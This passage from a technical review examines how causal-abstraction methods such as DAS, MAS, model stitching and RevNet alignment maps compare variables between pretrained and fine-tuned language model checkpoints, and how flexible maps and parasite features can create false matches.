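The range of a variable's values also affects how well it transfers. Grant trained further networks on chains of additions and subtractions, which require them to track both the running total and the number of operations left. The object count from Multi-Object exchanged well with the number of operations left but less well with the running total. When Grant limited the totals to between 1 and 10, the same range as the number of operations left, the exchange with the running total improved but still worked less well. The larger numbers therefore caused part of the original gap, and part may reflect a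 real difference between counting down and doing arithmetic.

A third cause of low scores is a variable that doesn't stay in one place. Small transformers trained on the counting task recompute the count at every token instead of carrying it forward, so changing the state at one token has little effect. MAS scores between these transformers and the recurrent networks were low, although the two kinds of network appeared similar on two standard measures of correlation between hidden states. Grant's stepwise version of MAS handles such cases by swapping the block at every token from the start of the text to a chosen point.

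For two checkpoints in which DAS finds the variable separately, frozen transfer and MAS together narrow down what fine-tuning did.

| Frozen subspace | MAS | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both | High | The directions survived, and the values can be translated |
| Fails | High | Fine-tuning rotated the encoding |
| Works in both | Low | The directions survived, but the values are spaced differently along them |
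| Fails | Low | The directions and the spacing both changed, or one checkpoint merges values that the other keeps apart |

None of these outcomes alone shows that the algorithm changed. If one checkpoint spaces the numbers 1 to 20 evenly and the other squeezes the larger ones together, no scaled rotation can match them, yet both may count the same way. The first row also doesn't rule out the reversed signs described at the start of this section, because MAS can learn to undo the reversal. To detect it, the experimenter can use one map for both checkpoints, which is a reasonable first test when they have a common origin.

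### Toxic and non-toxic fine-tunes

Grant also applied MAS to a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Some copies were fine-tuned on toxic text and others on non-toxic text, with three random seeds for each. The texts came from three datasets. One of these pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, and the rejected answers counted as toxic. Fine-tuning trained all the weights for 10,000 steps, with 128 texts per step.

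Each fine-tuned model then generated 64-token continuations of a set of prompts. From these continuations, Grant built 10,000 interventions for each pair of models. Each intervention used stepwise MAS to copy the shared block from one model's run into the other's, up to a randomly chosen token. The score was the share of the source model's subsequent tokens that the recipient predicted correctly.

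Toxic models matched one another better than they matched non-toxic models, but non-toxic models did not match one another better than they matched toxic ones by a statistically significant margin. Grant suggests that comparing a new model with known toxic and non-toxic ones could help diagnose toxicity.

The result provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning preserves an algorithm. All the models were fine-tuned from the same starting point, and the comparison left out the pretrained checkpoint. The shared block also stood for a single variable covering everything that affects the next token. Because no algorithm was specified, a high score can't show which computation the models share.

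The scores are also difficult to interpret because the recipient still receives the source's text after the swap, so it can predict many of the next tokens from ordinary knowledge of language, regardless of the swap's effect. If toxic models generate more repetitive text, they would score higher when paired with one another for that reason alone. Measuring accuracy without a swap would help separate the swap's effect from the predictability of the text. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of interventions suggests, because three toxic models form only three distinct pairs.

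### Exchanges between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version

Several studies have exchanged states between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, usually without a learned map. Most give both models the same input. *Weight Patching* (2026) defines this exchange as copying a component's activation from a specialised model into the pretrained model's run on the same text. This tests whether the activation is enough to produce the specialised behaviour. MAS, by contrast, uses two different inputs to test whether a value computed in one model has the same meaning in the other. A same-input exchange can leave the output unchanged because both models process that input in the same way.

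Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran such exchanges on two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, which had to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock measured how well their answers ranked the texts, on a scale where zero is chance and negative values mean that the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. He built hybrids by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint directly to the upper layers of the other, with no map in between. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 32 layers came from the checkpoint that supplied the lower layers.

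| Hybrid | Apertus, textbook summaries | OLMo 2, textbook summaries | Apertus, chat messages | OLMo 2, chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained throughout | +0.43 | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.07 |
| SFT throughout | −0.04 | −0.50 | −0.73 | +0.38 |
| Pretrained below, SFT above | +0.59 (8) | −0.01 (16) | −0.27 (8) | +0.10 (4) |
| SFT below, pretrained above | −0.50 (8) | −0.48 (6) | −0.31 (8) | −0.07 (8) |

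On the chat messages, putting a few pretrained layers at the bottom of the fine-tuned model removed most of the effect of fine-tuning, but putting eight fine-tuned layers at the bottom of the pretrained model produced almost none of it. Most of the effect appeared with 16 fine-tuned layers (−0.70 and +0.27). Someone who ran only the first exchange would have placed the change in the earliest layers, and running only the second with eight layers would have led them to place it higher up.

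The Apertus results on textbook summaries show a different problem. A hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers below pretrained ones scored −0.50, well below either original checkpoint, so its score did not simply reflect a difference transferred from one to the other. To test whether joining the checkpoints was itself disruptive, Laubrock repeated the procedure with true and false factual statements, which both checkpoints judged about equally well. The hybrids' scores stayed within 0.08 of the range between the originals, whereas on the summaries they fell up to 0.46 outside it. But as Laubrock points out, the models were near chance on the summaries, where small disturbances can easily reorder the texts, and far from chance on the facts.

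Laubrock's results also suggest that a learned map is most likely to be useful in the upper layers at the last token, where the model forms its answer. Probes trained on one checkpoint's states at the text tokens worked almost as well on the other checkpoint, but probes at the last token lost much more accuracy in the upper layers. Exchanging values without a map may therefore be adequate for information about the text but misleading for the answer.

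Late layers can also depend on changes that fine-tuning made to earlier ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) therefore recommends testing replaced late layers twice, once on the pretrained model's earlier states and once on the fine-tuned model's. If a late change works only with the fine-tuned states, it depends on the earlier changes. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports a similar dependence: when a fine-tuned model's stored attention states from earlier tokens are replaced with the pretrained model's, most of the conventions the fine-tuned model had learned disappear. In one of the paper's twelve tasks, however, replacing all the stored states made the models repeat themselves incoherently in 17% to 41% of completions, so a behaviour may also disappear because the replacement damaged the model more generally.

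### Why all four directions should be reported

An asymmetry can be the most interesting result of a comparison. For example, the pretrained checkpoint may encode a variable without using it for the task, and fine-tuning may then cause the model to use it.

| Swap | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Within the pretrained checkpoint | Fails | Nothing reads the value |
| Pretrained into fine-tuned | Works | The fine-tuned checkpoint reads the value |
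| Fine-tuned into pretrained | Fails | Nothing reads the value |
| Within the fine-tuned checkpoint | Works | The fine-tuned checkpoint reads the value |

The worst-direction score would be low, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the checkpoints have nothing in common. Someone who stitched only from the pretrained checkpoint into the fine-tuned one would make the opposite mistake and report a shared mechanism. All four scores together would show that the model learned the information in pretraining and learned to use it in fine-tuning.

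A map trained on swaps in one direction may not work in the other. Grant tested this with two counting networks by training maps without any swaps into one of them. The maps did poorly on swaps into that network, but improved when Grant added a second loss that pulled each swapped state towards a recorded state with the expected count.

Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* came closest to testing a named variable in all four directions between successive checkpoints. Dalton also used whole-state patching to try to move the carry digit between the two Olmo-3 checkpoints where DAS had failed to locate it. One checkpoint (the writer) supplied the states for the eight tokens before a column's calculation, and either the same checkpoint or the other (the reader) continued from them. Dalton measured how far states from a problem with the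 opposite carry moved the reader towards the digit expected after the swap. To remove any disturbance caused merely by crossing checkpoints, he then subtracted the effect of the writer's states for the reader's own problem.

On naturally written solutions, the average shifts at layer 27 were as follows, in natural-log units of probability.

| | Read by the SFT checkpoint | Read by the final checkpoint |
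|---|---|---|
| Written by the SFT checkpoint | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Written by the final checkpoint | 0.21 | 0.27 |

If each checkpoint had its own code for the carry, the two same-checkpoint shifts should be larger than the two crossed ones. The estimated advantage for matching checkpoints was close to zero (−0.025), but this estimate comes from only 15 pairs of problems. In a controlled test on 64 other pairs, the same intervention had almost no effect within either checkpoint and never produced the full expected answer. Dalton therefore found no sign that the code had changed, but he also had not found a working carry variable to compare between the checkpoints.

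His subtraction would also be useful in a MAS experiment. If transferring a value between checkpoints lowers accuracy even when both run the same input, some of the failure on different inputs comes from the transfer itself.

### Maps that never see the task

MAS and stitching both train their maps on the task's outputs. Another option is to fit the map on ordinary text, then test whether it carries the variable. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) does this with directions for particular concepts. It runs two models on the same neutral text and finds the linear map, with a constant offset, that best predicts the second model's hidden states from the first's. The fit uses no examples of the concept, so the map isn't tailored to the test. A direction mapped from the first model works in the second only if the map aligns the two models' encodings of that concept. Mapping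 from the second model to the first requires a separate fit.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) takes a direction in Gemma-2 2B that changes the language of the model's replies and transfers it to the larger Gemma-2 9B, using maps between the models' hidden states. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it on others. It compares the results with those from a random direction and from a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs.

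The same approach should be easier for a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version, because their states have the same size and a common origin. The experimenter would fit the map on neutral text, use it to copy the variable's subspace in both directions, and compare the IIAs with those from MAS. If the map fitted on neutral text gives IIAs as high as those from MAS, training the map on the task can't explain the match. If MAS gives much higher IIAs, either it has corrected for a real change that wasn't apparent in the neutral text, or its training has created part of the match.

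## How flexible the learned map may be

The match a learned map can create depends on which maps the experimenter allows. DAS uses rotations and MAS uses scaled rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction requires only an invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement is too weak. If the experimenter may use any invertible map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under a few further conditions that language models probably meet.

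### Why an unrestricted map can always succeed

The proof in effect uses the map as a lookup table. For example, hierarchical equality with three shapes has 81 possible inputs, which we can number so that (A, A, B, C) is input 1 and (A, B, C, C) is input 2. If the network's hidden state is different on each input, an invertible map can send the state on input 1 to the code (1, 1), the state on input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, although under the hypothesis the first holds the variable and the second holds everything else.

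Suppose we now copy the first coordinate from input 2 into the run on input 1. The result is (2, 1), a code that no ordinary run produces. The map must turn this code back into a hidden state, and we can choose which one. We can tell from the code which input was the source and which was the recipient, which is enough to work out the expected output. We then choose a state from which the network gives that output, which is True if the hypothesised variable is left equality and False if it is the identity of the first object. Doing this for all 6,480 pairs of different inputs gives the same network an IIA of 100% for either algorithm.

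The full proof builds such a map for each layer in turn, so it also covers algorithms with several variables. It relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of texts and digital images. It ensures that there are always enough unused hidden states for the table.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, since otherwise a code could not identify its input. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes the same claim about language models generally.
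- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that some common types of network cannot produce every possible list of output numbers, but the theorem only needs each answer to be able to get the highest score.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
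- The network solves the task. If the source and recipient are the same input, the swap gives an ordinary code such as (1, 1). The map must then return the ordinary hidden state, and the network's own answer has to be correct.

A network that fails the task can still have a high IIA. With the lookup table in the example, a network that answered every input wrongly would miss the expected output only on the 81 pairs with identical inputs, giving an IIA of 98.8%.

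If any map is allowed, both the pretrained and the fine-tuned checkpoint will align with the hypothesised algorithm, but also with every rival. Their alignment with the hypothesised algorithm is therefore not evidence that either checkpoint implements it. Exchanging values between the checkpoints would not help, because the map's lookup table could also cover input pairs whose source ran in the other checkpoint.

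### What reversible networks learned in practice

The theorem would matter less if nobody could find such maps. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and compared them. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks which ones to swap. The linear map is a rotation, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network (RevNet), which splits the state into two halves, a and b, and changes each by an amount computed from the other:

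a′ = a + F(b), then b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G are small neural networks. Subtraction undoes the step no matter how complicated F and G are: b = b′ − G(a′), then a = a′ − F(b). Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

They first tested a network with three layers of 16 neurons that performed the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. With the linear map, IIA for the two algorithms that use equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network represents these variables.

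The most flexible maps also scored over 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights, where guessing scores about 50%. A random network has not learned to compare objects, but its hidden state still contains information about the input, so a flexible map can probably do the comparison itself.

The algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% with all three maps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the RevNet scored over 99% on those same swaps. With the full training set, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data, so apparently it could not memorise that many swaps.

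Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The input is three pairs of objects, and P, Q and R stand for whether the two objects match in the first, second and third pairs, respectively. The answer is True if Q is true and at least one of P and R is too. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately, then joins them with "or". The other computes Q and "P or R", then joins them with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold the first algorithm's variables in their second layer, and others to hold the second algorithm's variables there, using the swap-based training that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. The table gives approximate IIAs for that layer.

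| Network trained to use | Linear map: "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" | Linear map: "Q and (P or R)" | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" | 1.00 | 0.75 | Almost no difference between the algorithms |
| "Q and (P or R)" | 0.65 | 1.00 | Perfect for both |

If the first network were a pretrained checkpoint and the second its fine-tuned version, an experimenter using the linear map would find that fine-tuning had changed the algorithm. With the RevNet, both algorithms would seem to fit both checkpoints, so an experimenter who tested only one algorithm would wrongly report that fine-tuning had preserved it.

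### The same maps along a training run

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on name completion (also called indirect object identification). A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers swapped half of the mapped coordinates at the middle layer.

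Only the two larger models learned the task. But with a RevNet as the learned map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with all four model sizes at random initialisation. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their randomly initialised versions. The researchers suspect that late in training, the hidden states of these small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

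They then trained maps of different depths on successive checkpoints of the 410M model, which starts to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the training run |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer RevNet | Near perfect at every step, including random weights |
| Four-layer RevNet | Near perfect at most steps, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- and two-layer RevNets | Imperfect early on, perfect later |
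| Linear map | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy, and is close to perfect only at the end |

These curves compare checkpoints of one model, and the conclusion depends on the map. With the eight-layer RevNet, the random weights seem no different from the finished model. With the linear map, the variable seems to appear as the model learns the task. The linear map's result is far more plausible, because random weights cannot contain a learned way of completing names. But a pretrained checkpoint isn't random, so there may be no such obvious reason to prefer one result when comparing it with a fine-tuned checkpoint.

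Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear map is more informative here, but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so this map too may have learned part of the task.

### Comparing the simplest map that works

One could instead set a target IIA, such as 95%, and compare how complex a map each checkpoint needs to reach it. For the 410M model, the required complexity falls during training. If a pretrained checkpoint needed a four-layer RevNet and its fine-tuned version needed only a rotation, one could reasonably suspect that fine-tuning had made the variable easier to read.

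The main obstacle is that there is no agreed scale of complexity. A RevNet can have more or wider layers, and the experimenter can swap more coordinates. In the equality network, IIA rose with both the RevNet's width and the number of swapped coordinates. Linear maps also vary in flexibility. Choosing a subspace of k dimensions in a state of d numbers means setting k(d − k) independent numbers. In a state of 4,096 numbers, that is 4,095 for a single direction and about 1.5 million for 400 dimensions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, stays at the low end of this range by using a single direction at each site.

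It is also hard to show that no simpler map would work. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the random 31M model, the loss stayed flat for about two thousand steps and then suddenly dropped. An experimenter who stopped during the plateau would have concluded that the map was too simple. Sutter and colleagues also tested five other training runs of the 410M model. One of these models learned the task, but even complex maps failed to align it, probably because the maps had trained badly.

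The required complexity can also change for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. The dip at step 1,000 may have occurred because the model was then predicting mostly from word frequencies and ignoring the context. In some networks trained on the three-pair task, the linear map's IIA for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" rose and then fell in the last two layers, while the RevNet's stayed near perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these networks first stored the variables linearly and later switched to a non-linear code, in which case the algorithm survived. The networks may instead have stopped using the variables, leaving the RevNet to compute them itself, in which case the algorithm did not survive.

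As with IIA, the experimenter should repeat the search for every rival algorithm. If the same algorithm needed a simpler map than its rivals in both checkpoints, that would be better evidence that the checkpoints share it than finding equally simple maps after testing only one hypothesis.

Researchers who train probes face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They have tried measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. No method has become standard. Counting bits seems the most promising for checkpoints, because it measures a map's complexity and its errors in the same unit. The problem is also unsolved for causal abstraction, and *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) leaves parsimony to future work.

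### Does the theorem matter if the map must generalise?

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as extreme overfitting. In their main name-completion test, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When they used separate sets of names, even complex maps could no longer align the random 410M model, which showed that its earlier match was false. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well.

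Testing on new inputs rules out a map that only memorises pairs, but not one that has learned to carry out the hypothesised algorithm itself. In the three-pair task, the objects are random lists of numbers, so the test inputs were already new, and the RevNets still matched networks to an algorithm those networks had not been trained to use.

### Why linear maps are a reasonable restriction

The theorem does not apply to linear maps because they don't let us freely choose which hidden state a swap produces. In the proof, we could assign (2, 1) to any unused hidden state. With a rotation, the two hidden states and the chosen subspace completely determine the new state, and the network determines whether that state leads to the expected output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can still produce false matches, but it no longer follows that every algorithm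 fits every network.

Restricting the map to a rotation is justified only if networks store variables linearly. The main alternatives are that each variable has its own neurons, so even a rotation is unnecessary, or that variables are stored non-linearly, so a rotation could miss them. One argument for linear storage is that attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the normalised state by a matrix, so they can pick out a direction in one step but would need more steps to decode a non-linear variable.

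In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues cite findings of linear representations for arithmetic, entity tracking, truthfulness and grammar. They knew of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. Some small networks are clear exceptions. Some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, and no rotation can separate them. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this is less of a problem because DAS can swap the whole plane containing the circle.

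The training data may affect how well the linear assumption holds. *Beyond Decodability* reports that vision models developed linear structure only when their training data was highly diverse. Linear maps may therefore suit large pretrained models better than the small networks that researchers often use to test alignment methods.

A compromise would be to allow non-linear changes within each variable's coordinates but not between variables. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) start with a representation in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. They prove that re-encoding each block separately, even non-linearly, preserves every high-level model built on those blocks, with or without rearranging the coordinates afterwards, and that any other invertible change breaks at least one.

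The circuit that stores left equality and the final answer, but not right equality, shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. To set right equality to True in that circuit, the experimenter would have to set the answer to the current value of left equality, so there is no fixed value to write in. The lookup table in the proof mixes variables even more, because every coordinate depends on the whole input.

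The experimenter could use a rotation to find the blocks in the pretrained checkpoint, then learn a separate non-linear translation for each block in the fine-tuned one. Zaghw and colleagues did something similar with small autoencoders trained separately on synthetic data, and interventions carried over with approximately the intended effects. But their theorem assumes that the blocks are known, so a false match in the pretrained checkpoint would also carry over to the fine-tuned one.

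### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

The theorem strengthens an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements any program. Many philosophers replied that the system's causal structure must also match the program's, but the lookup table meets that requirement too.

Geiger and colleagues accept this result and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any invertible map, since the map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that this does not make the algorithm a good explanation of the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by the two-equality algorithm should also be able to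 compare pairs of arrows, if the child can tell up from down. An arbitrary map gives no reason to expect this kind of generalisation.

They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the required maps, even with RevNets. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but RevNets learned maps for the other algorithms, including on random networks. The argument from prediction is stronger because it doesn't depend on how hard the maps are to learn.

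Geiger and colleagues say a good explanation should help predict, among other things, the effects of fine-tuning. One way to test this is to learn a map, linear or not, in the pretrained checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. A lookup table tied to exact hidden states would probably fail once fine-tuning had shifted them, while a map that captures how the network stores the variable would be more likely to keep working. Sutter and colleagues did not report such a test. As with a frozen rotation, failure would not prove that the algorithm had changed. Success would not be conclusive either, because a RevNet that computes the variable from the input could also work in both checkpoints. The experimenter would therefore need to test maps learned for rival algorithms in the same way.

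## Matches that a linear map can create

A rotation can combine two directions that the network keeps separate, although it can't act as a lookup table the way an unrestricted map can. If one direction varies with the input and the other can change the output, swapping values along a combination of the two may give the expected output, even though the network never passes information from one to the other.

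### An unread direction joined to a silent one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this works in a network that copies its input, x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

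If the recipient input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the third neuron changes the output to 5, while swapping the first or the second alone leaves it at 1. Another option is to swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). The recipient's state therefore becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This swap produces the expected output without changing the third neuron, which carries x, because the first neuron differs between the inputs and the second affects the output.

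A transformer's MLPs can contain many such combinations. GPT-2 Small expands its 768-dimensional hidden state to 3,072 activations inside each MLP, then multiplies these by a matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers again. The activations can therefore vary with the input along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a false direction of this kind in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

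The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in that MLP's activations and another in the hidden state after layer 8. They swapped the values along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and tested on new names and a new sentence template. Their score is the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in logits, that the swap removes. A score of 100% means the model has no preference, and a higher score means it prefers the wrong name.

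| What the swap replaces | Preference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

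Swapping the MLP direction removed nearly half of the preference, while swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. The direction lost most of its effect without its unread part, which can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect in the equivalent test. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the hidden-state direction genuine.

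They then trained a direction in an MLP with random weights. Each swap along this direction changed the random MLP's output, and they added that change to the real MLP's output. This direction had an even larger effect, so success did not depend on anything the real MLP had learned. They expect similar directions in most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information through the hidden state, and recommend applying DAS to the hidden state itself.

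### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, and they think these directions reflect how a network actually represents information. Inputs produce only some of the possible hidden states, and those states can vary along directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation can therefore have a large component that later layers don't use.

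Wu and colleagues' example is the third neuron of the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When Wu and colleagues keep only the read part, swapping 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the neuron would be an illusion too.

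The result of 1.8 depends on using the read part at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues' procedure swaps everything along the read direction, which amounts to stretching that part to length 1 and gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network rescaling removes the objection. However, the false direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with a single output reads only one direction. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test separates genuine directions from false ones.

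Wu and colleagues also suggest that the network copies x in two ways at once, like a program that computes x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that if we rotate the hidden layer's coordinates, the false direction takes over the third neuron's role. But they argue that the equivalent rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP's activations with the hidden state that bypasses the MLP, and that these two parts of the model have different functions.

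In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 Small. They interpret an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that completes about 92% of the prompts correctly, as a failure to find the variable. They distrust the preference score because it would count a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a loss of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. But in the experiment, the model favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and the intervention removed 46.7% of that preference, leaving roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that changing one component among several rarely changes an answer, but that changing three with this effect would. A 100-dimensional subspace in the same MLP removed 62% of the preference and reached an IIA of 13%.

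In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Most of the effect again depended on a part of the direction that the model doesn't read. This experiment is easier to criticise because they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues object, this tests only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer, and the direction may not work for any other fact.

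The two groups agree on where GPT-2 Small holds the position signal. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached an IIA of about 70% in the hidden state after layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output and 4% in the MLP activations. The groups disagree about whether a swap can be evidence that the model uses a variable if it depends on a part of the activations that later layers don't use. The random-weights result favours Makelov and colleagues, because a method that succeeds in an untrained MLP can't show what a trained one does. But this particular direction would not have misled anyone who required a high IIA.

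If a false direction scored well, it could keep scoring well after fine-tuning even when the real one no longer did. Suppose the copying network has a fourth neuron, so that its hidden state is (x, 0, x, 0) and its output is 2·h2 + h3 + h4, and fine-tuning moves the signal from the third neuron to the fourth, changing the hidden state to (x, 0, 0, x). A frozen swap of the third neuron now fails, which correctly shows that the variable has moved. But a frozen swap along the mixture of the first two neurons still gives 5 in both checkpoints, so an experimenter who had learned that direction would report that the variable had stayed in place.

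Both groups studied single models, so we can only infer that this could happen with real checkpoints. It is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. If fine-tuning changes only the attention heads, as some low-rank methods do, the MLPs' output matrices stay the same, and so do the directions that don't affect those matrices' outputs.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that false matches can also score well. They invented a grammar rule in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But a model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she" and its number to choose between "is" and "are", and an alignment map can connect gender to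 number.

The simplest example adds one neuron to an ordinary English language model. The neuron's value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. No other part of the model uses it, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. But a linear map that mixes this neuron with the direction controlling the verb's number can still make gender appear to control the verb. Trained models often contain directions that a map could use in the same way.

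Sutter and colleagues define the general case in three steps:

- A discriminative direction separates two groups of inputs. The states of one group all lie above some positive threshold along it, and those of the other group all lie below the corresponding negative threshold.
- A steering direction controls the output. Pushing a state above a threshold along it produces one answer, and pushing it below the negative threshold produces the other.
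- An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along the discriminative direction to move states along the steering direction, although the two operate independently in the network.

They don't define "independently" precisely, but they offer two conditions, either of which should normally be enough: the two features are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the network uses the other. The directions in GPT-2's MLP are a special case. In general, the network can use the discriminative direction for something else, and the steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs. Removing the part the network doesn't read, as Makelov and colleagues did, may therefore fail to expose a parasite feature.

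### Why a little stretching helps

A rotation has to read a difference and write it back along the same direction. A general linear map can use two. Swapping its first coordinate gives

h′ = h_recipient + (r · (h_source − h_recipient)) w

where r is the direction it reads and w the direction it writes. The only constraint is that r · w = 1.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is the subject's gender, −1 for the man and +1 for the woman. The second controls the verb and is −1.5 for both subjects. Negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". We swap the woman's value into the run on the man, whose state is (−1, −1.5).

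| Map | Reads along | Writes along | New state | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −0.5) | is |
| General linear map | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2.5) | are |

A rotation can pass on at most half of the gender difference, which is too little to change the verb here, whereas the linear map can amplify the difference. But if the gender values were −2 and +2, the rotation would produce (0, 0.5), and the verb would change to "are". Rotations can therefore also create matches, but they need more widely separated groups than the linear map does.

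Sutter and colleagues proved both results. For linear maps, every swap can succeed if

g / s > (m + t) / 2δ

δ is the discriminative threshold, t is the steering threshold, and g is the smallest distance between any state and the steering threshold. s is the largest spread within a group along the discriminative direction, and m is the largest value that any state takes along the steering direction. The condition ensures that the map can amplify differences between groups enough to change the answer without amplifying differences within a group enough to change it. For rotations, δ must exceed m + t, and the spread within groups must also stay within a limit.

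The maps in these experiments are only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. Each map rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible 2 × 2 matrix to the first two coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The swap replaces only the first coordinate. The scaled rotations of MAS don't add this flexibility when the swap is within one model, because the scaling cancels when the map is undone.

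### Verbs, sums and reviews

For the invented grammar rule, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 sentence pairs in Pythia-1B and tested them on 50 others. The more flexible maps controlled the verb more strongly than rotations, though rotations also had some effect. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, at 12-fold and 13-fold. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the rotations may have found parasite features there too, which would mean ordinary DAS is also at risk.

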